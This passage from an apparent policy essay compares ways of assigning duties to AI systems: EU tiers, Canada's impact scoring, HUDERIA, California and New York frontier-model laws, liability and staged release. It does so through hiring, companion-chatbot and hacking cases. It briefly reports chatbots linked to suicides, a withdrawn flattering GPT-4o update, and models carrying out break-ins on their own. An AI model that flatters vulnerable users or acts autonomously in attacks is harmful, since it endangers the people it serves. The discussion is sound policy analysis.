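Character.AI sold conversation with invented characters, so emotional attachment was close to the product's purpose. It was further from ChatGPT's purpose. The boy in California first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to his parents' complaint, which gives only one side of the case. A tier based on intended purpose can't account for a change in use from homework to conversations about despair.

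In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them worse. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and some of the 1.2 million may have found it helpful. But a company that has published this figure can't call such conversations rare or unforeseeable.

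In the EU, these chatbots' tier depends heavily on how their makers describe them. A chatbot that a company markets as a treatment for depression is likely to be a medical device, with strict controls, but the same chatbot probably isn't one if the company calls it a wellbeing tool. The European Commission found that most self-help chatbots don't match any use in Annex III, though one that recognises emotions could be high-risk. Emotion recognition covers voices but not typed text, so a companion chatbot that detects sadness in someone's voice could have high-risk duties, while one that detects it in their messages has none.

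One EU government asked whether self-help chatbots should be high-risk, and respondents to the consultation repeatedly raised companion chatbots too. The Commission replied that the worst cases might already be illegal manipulation, and that telling users they are talking to an AI could reduce some of the risks. The second point isn't very persuasive, because someone can know a chatbot is a machine and still rely on it when nobody else is awake. Even if the Commission changed its mind, it would struggle to classify these chatbots as high-risk under Article 7, because emotional support doesn't fit easily into any of the eight areas.

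California could define a new category instead of fitting the problem into an existing list. Its law covers chatbots that are *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors.

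Companies had already begun to change their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the California parents sued and a few months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November, 13 months after the Florida lawsuit. Liability and bad publicity seem to have prompted changes at least as quickly as legislation did, but only after the deaths that led to the lawsuits.

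### How long the corrections took

OpenAI released the four models in Williams and colleagues' study of Deployment Simulation between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every 2.3 months. At that pace, the delays come to this many models:

| Case | First evidence | Legal response | Delay | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexualised images, EU | Reports about Grok, January 2026 | Ban applies, December 2026 | 11 months | 5 |
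| Chatbots, California | Report of the Belgian death, March 2023 | Law applies, January 2026 | 33 months | 14 |
| Chatbots, EU | Report of the Belgian death, March 2023 | No change to the tiers by December 2026 | Over 44 months | 19 |

The length of each delay depends heavily on where the count begins. The response to sexualised images took about nine years if counted from 2017, and California's response took 14 months if counted from the Florida lawsuit. The number of models released also depends on what counts as a new model, because three of those four releases were updates to GPT-5. If a generation is the 29 months OpenAI took to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the EU's ban arrived in less than half a generation.

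A law can be slow to pass and still apply to current systems. The ban on sexualised images describes the output, so it covers next year's image generators as well as Grok. Frequent releases are a bigger problem for evidence than for the law, because a company can argue that findings about an old model don't apply to its replacement.

Supporters of the Act can fairly cite the ban as proof that lawmakers can learn from an unforeseen harm. The ban applied 11 months after the scandal, whereas governments took decades to get lead out of petrol. Legislators also made providers responsible for misuse they could foresee, rather than just adding one more intended use to a list.

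The less favourable reading is that people had to be harmed first, and in large numbers, even though the danger had been public knowledge for years. This is the more serious point because the Act's own correction procedures did so little. Incident reports hadn't begun, the yearly review came after the political deal, and Article 7 didn't apply. Parliament acted on a visible scandal involving an easily defined harm. Harm from chatbots is much harder to define, since it builds up over weeks of conversation and the same product may help one user and hurt another. The EU has so far responded to chatbot harm by collecting more evidence, and the first scheduled review that could lead to a new area in Annex III is in August 2028, more than five years after the Belgian report.

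## Other ways to decide which systems carry which duties

A dangerous use outside the eight areas of Annex III can go without high-risk duties for years, so some governments don't base duties on a list of intended uses. They may instead score each deployment, regulate developers by how powerful their models are, leave courts to award damages, or let a product reach more people as evidence about it builds up.

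Three cases show how these approaches differ: the CV-ranking program, a general chatbot that people ask for medical or emotional advice, and a model that can help someone break into computer systems. Under the AI Act, the CV program is high-risk. The chatbot is mostly subject to transparency duties, unless its maker advertises it so broadly that the draft guidelines treat high-risk uses as intended. The model that can help with break-ins probably falls under the systemic-risk rules, which depend on the 10^25 threshold rather than on use.

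### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must score an automated system before they use it to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The department works out its level in three steps:

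1. It adds up the risk points to get a raw score.
2. If its safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available, it takes 15% off the raw score.
3. It divides the result by 169. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment covers matters that the EU's list leaves out. A department must state whether a decision's effects are reversible, how long they could last, and how badly the system could affect someone it wrongly overlooks, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

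Suppose a department wants to use the CV-ranking program to choose whom to interview. The maximums below come from the current version, but the points are invented:

| Area | Points | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 11 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 10 | 15 |
| Decision | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | 27 | 52 |
| Data | 30 | 55 |
| Raw score | 90 | 169 |

The raw score is 53% of the maximum, which puts the program at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, it just passes the 80% mark. The program's score then drops to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which moves it down to Level II. With 61 points, the program would have stayed at Level III.

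Something like this seems to have happened with a real hiring tool. The Treasury Board Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a pilot of Knockri, which automatically interviews job candidates and scores their answers. Its raw score was 33, and its safeguards scored 37 points, which lowered the final score to 28 and put the tool at Level I. An older edition of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives maximums of 126 and 46. On those figures, Knockri's raw score was 26%, just inside Level II, and its safeguards reached 80.4%. One point fewer for safeguards would have left it at Level II, where the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review by outside experts or other reviewers. Level I requires no peer review and allows decisions without direct human involvement.

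The department planned to review every candidate regardless of the program's score, and candidates could choose an interview with a person instead. Even so, a tool that the EU would place in its high-risk tier received the lowest of Canada's four levels. The department that scored the tool also maintains the questionnaire.

A more general weakness of adding up points is that low scores in some areas can hide a very high score in another. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero everywhere else would get 52 out of 169, or 31%, which puts it at Level II, "moderate impact". A department with good safeguards would need a raw score of about 89% to reach Level IV. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk makes a system look safer.

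The Canadian scheme covers what people do with software better than the EU's does. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers programs that follow rules based on human judgement as well as those that learn from data. The spreadsheet macro that rejects applicants with less than three years' experience would therefore usually be covered, though it is outside the AI Act. So would the meeting summariser, whatever its maker intended, if officials used its summaries to decide who qualified for a benefit.

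But the scheme applies to only about 97 federal institutions. A private employer can use a system to rank CVs without scoring that system first, and the scheme doesn't protect a member of the public who asks a commercial chatbot about chest pain. It also doesn't cover criminals' use of a model.

### Starting with the context

HUDERIA, a method from the Council of Europe, has a wider scope but no legal force. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Any company or public body can use all or part of HUDERIA to assess an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

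The process in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) normally begins with a context-based risk analysis. The team first describes the system, where people will use it and whom it could affect. It then looks for risk factors in the field where the system will operate, how developers built it, and the arrangements for using it, such as staff training and protection against unintended uses. Next, the team lists possible effects on people's rights. It judges the severity of each effect by its seriousness, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether it is reversible. It considers probability separately. The results determine how thorough the rest of the process should be.

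The remaining parts are consultation with people who may be affected, a fuller risk assessment, and a plan to reduce the risks and provide remedies. The team is supposed to repeat the analysis when the system or its surroundings change. It should also consider at the outset whether AI is a suitable solution, which addresses Kaminski's complaint that risk regulation assumes people will use the technology.

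This method is a better starting point for the chatbot than intended purpose. A team that asked who would use a chatbot at three in the morning might well think of people in despair, and would then have to consider how vulnerable they were. For the CV program, the team would look at the employer's past hiring as well as the software. The method resembles the scenario-based classification that Novelli and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't use the result to assign a legal tier.

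The process is also voluntary, and the companies most likely to follow it are probably those that would have been fairly careful anyway. A developer of a model with millions of users can't analyse every context in which people will use it, so its analysis of the hacking case would soon become an assessment of what the model can do.

### California and New York regulate the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, assigns duties by training compute and developer revenue rather than by a model's use. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish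 a summary of their risk assessment and describe the role of outside evaluators.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. This requirement covers unreleased research models, whose treatment under the AI Act was much disputed. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

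New York's RAISE Act is now similar to California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that removed this ban. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, a shorter deadline than California's, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

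Neither law sets a limit on acceptable risk. Each developer chooses and publishes its own thresholds, and can be penalised for ignoring them. Outsiders can hold the developer to those thresholds, but a developer with a weak framework can comply with the law by following that framework.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The CV program would not meet this definition, and neither would a chatbot that contributed to one suicide or to many separate ones.

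California's law may not cover much of the hacking case. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the definition includes expert-level help to a person, but for cyberattacks it includes only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model could help human hackers do great damage and still fall outside that part of the definition. The break-ins of 2026, in which models acted on their own, fit the wording better, but they don't appear to have caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

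### Should rules target uses or capabilities?

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that rules should generally target how people use AI and the consequences of that use. Programs for hiring, lending and choosing tenants raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, legal documents or computer code, which raise different concerns. Rules that cover every use of such a model have to ignore the details that make a particular use dangerous, so Wang and colleagues call them broad in scope but "shallow in substance". These rules rely instead on technical properties such as size and training computation, which are easy to measure but are poor indicators of most harms.

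Technical rules can also push developers toward methods that escape the rule without reducing the danger. The paper's example is EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with the same commercial traits. These crops may be no safer and may even be riskier. Similarly, an AI developer could train a model just below a threshold and get the missing ability from better data or longer computation during use.

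This argument is convincing for the CV program. An unfair ranking harms an applicant whatever the size of the model, and the employer is easy to find. The argument is also fairly convincing for the chatbot, because people confided in ELIZA in the 1960s, when no computer could have come close to any of today's thresholds.

Duties based on use work much less well for hacking, because they need somebody who will declare the use and answer to a regulator, and criminals won't. Hacking is already a crime almost everywhere, so stricter rules on that use would add little. Attackers may also be anonymous and abroad, so the developer is often the only party that a regulator can identify and reach before an attack. Without knowing who the attacker will be, the developer can test what the model can do, make it refuse some requests and watch for suspicious accounts.

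Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They would allow rules based on technical properties if rules about uses are impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the costs. They think catastrophic misuse might qualify. They also mention filters that stop image generators from making sexual images of real people. The EU has required something similar since 2 December.

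A model that can help with cyberattacks seems to meet the first condition, and the incidents of 2026 make the second easier to satisfy than it was when the EU drafted its Act. Whether it meets the third depends on the duty. Testing a model and reporting incidents is a small burden compared with the harm of a serious attack. But keeping the model from everyone would deprive the people who defend hospitals and banks of a tool for finding weaknesses before criminals do. Capability is therefore a good reason to require tests and security, but a weaker one to forbid a release.

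Another option is to regulate a different step on the way to harm. Making a biological weapon takes materials and a laboratory as well as information, so Wang and colleagues recommend finding the physical barriers that still work and strengthening them. A company that screens orders for dangerous biological materials can stop a buyer whichever model the buyer consulted. Quick repairs and good backups are the equivalent defenses against cyberattacks, though a model that carries out the whole attack itself leaves fewer steps at which to stop it.

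### What an injured person must prove

Liability lets everyone release what they like and makes them pay if it goes wrong. The details vary by country, but somebody who sues a company for negligence generally has to prove that:

- the company owed them a duty of care
- it took less care than a reasonable company would have
- this caused the injury
- the injury is of a kind the law compensates.

Foreseeability limits how far this responsibility extends. Wang and colleagues call it a "bedrock limitation" on liability in most cases. A court generally considers whether a reasonable company could have foreseen this kind of harm to this kind of person. The claimant usually doesn't need to show that anyone could have predicted the exact chain of events or the severity of the injury. The dental patient's lawyer wouldn't need to prove that the summariser's maker had considered penicillin, only that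 it should have expected someone to rely on a summary where an omission could injure a patient. This standard suits forecasters' record, since they have been better at predicting the kind of harm than its scale.

American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

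B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. In the first example of the summariser, consultations caused €10,000 of expected harm a year. An on-screen warning that cost €2,000 and halved this harm would save €5,000, so leaving it out would be careless.

Product liability is usually easier on the claimant, who must prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, so the summariser's maker could owe the patient compensation even though the AI Act's tiers don't take the dentist's use into account. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant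 has shown that it is likely. The company has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but its own ignorance of the defect is not a defence.

General-purpose models make liability harder to assign. Courts don't hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan over the phone, and developers can argue that their models are similar. In US law, a company that supplies a part for someone else's product is normally liable only if the part was defective or the company was substantially involved in building it into the product. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule assumes the part stays separate. Once another firm has retrained a model and built it into a product, experts may be unable to tell which company's work caused a mistake, and arguing over this makes the lawsuit longer and more expensive.

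The three cases fare quite differently in court:

Discrimination law helps most with the CV program. In the United States, an applicant can often win without proving intent to discriminate, by showing that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes one group and that the employer can't justify it. A federal court in California has also let Derek Mobley sue Workday, which makes screening software, as an agent of the employers that rejected him. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system. Few applicants have that much evidence, and the EU's new product rules won't help them because discrimination alone doesn't count as damage.

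In the chatbot case, causation is the main obstacle, since a person in despair usually has several troubles. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the Florida mother's claims against Character.AI to go ahead, including product liability claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

The victim of a hack may never learn which AI model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one. If the victim does find out, the developer can argue that the criminal's decision was the real cause. That defence is weaker if the developer had publicly reported that its model was good at hacking, because the crime was then foreseeable.

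This can discourage developers from measuring harms. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning was useful to the public, but it will also help anyone who sues the company. If liability were the only rule, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to make such estimates. A legal duty to look for harms and publish the results makes that advice harder to follow, so liability works better alongside ex ante rules than as a substitute for them.

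### Permission that widens with evidence

The last approach turns staged release into a form of regulation, in which an authority extends or withdraws permission as results come in.

Regulatory sandboxes are the best-known version. Under the AI Act, a provider agrees on a plan with a national authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time. At the end, the provider gets a report that can speed up later compliance checks. The authority won't fine a provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but the provider remains liable for any damage to others. A sandbox doesn't change the system's tier, so the CV program would still be high-risk when released, but its maker would know more about how it treats applicants.

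Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced an agreement that lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for common medicines. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the program can renew prescriptions in that class by itself. This makes permission depend directly on evidence, but 250 renewals is a small sample. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the error rate could still be up to 1.2% by the rule of three, or 120 mistakes in the next 10,000 renewals.

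A regulator could instead let each stage depend on the size of the last. If n uses pass without a serious failure and the next stage has m uses, the rule of three puts the expected number of failures in that stage at no more than about

3 × m / n

A regulator willing to risk 30 failures per stage could therefore make each stage ten times as large as the one before. Starting from 250 uses, a product with no recorded failures would reach 25 million uses in five steps. The regulator would need to know how many failures it could tolerate and how to recognise one, but it wouldn't need to know the failure rate beforehand.

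Failures are fairly easy to recognise in prescriptions, because a doctor can check each one. They are harder to recognise with the CV program, where somebody would have to follow up the rejected applicants, and with emotional advice, where the harm may take months to appear.

Releasing the hacking model first to people who defend computer systems would instead give them time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. But a first stage without misuse wouldn't show that a wider release was safe, because people who want to do harm wouldn't have had access. The developer should therefore base the timing of wider access on how many weaknesses the defenders have fixed.

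### The three cases compared

The table shows when each approach would take effect and to whom it would apply. The last column lists what somebody has to know before any harm occurs.

| Approach | CV program | Chatbot used for advice | Model that can help hackers | What it requires in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU tiers and model rules | Before sale, on the provider (from December 2027) | At release, on the provider, mainly to disclose that it is AI | Before release, on the model's provider | The intended purpose or, for models, the training computation |
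| Canada's score | Before use, on a federal department | Before use, only if officials use it for decisions | Never | The decision, the people affected and the data |
| HUDERIA | At any stage, on anyone who volunteers | Same | Same | The context and who could be hurt |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Never | Only for a catastrophic risk | Before release and after incidents, on large developers | Training computation, revenue and which catastrophes to look for |
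| Liability | After a rejection, on the employer and perhaps the software company | After an injury, on the chatbot's company | After an attack, on the attacker and only rarely on the developer | Nothing for the court, but the company must anticipate the kind of harm to avoid paying |
| Sandboxes and limited release | During a trial, on the provider | Same, if the trial lasts long enough | During a limited release, on the developer | What counts as a failure and when to stop |

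People affected by the CV program have the most protection, because legislators, departments and courts can all identify the decision and the person it affects. Duties for the hacking model can only help before an attack if they fall on the developer. The chatbot is the hardest case for every approach because its makers don't intend it as a therapist, its danger doesn't come from unusual computing power, and the injury is difficult to trace. California's law on companion chatbots comes closest to addressing this case, because the law depends on what a chatbot can do rather than its stated purpose.
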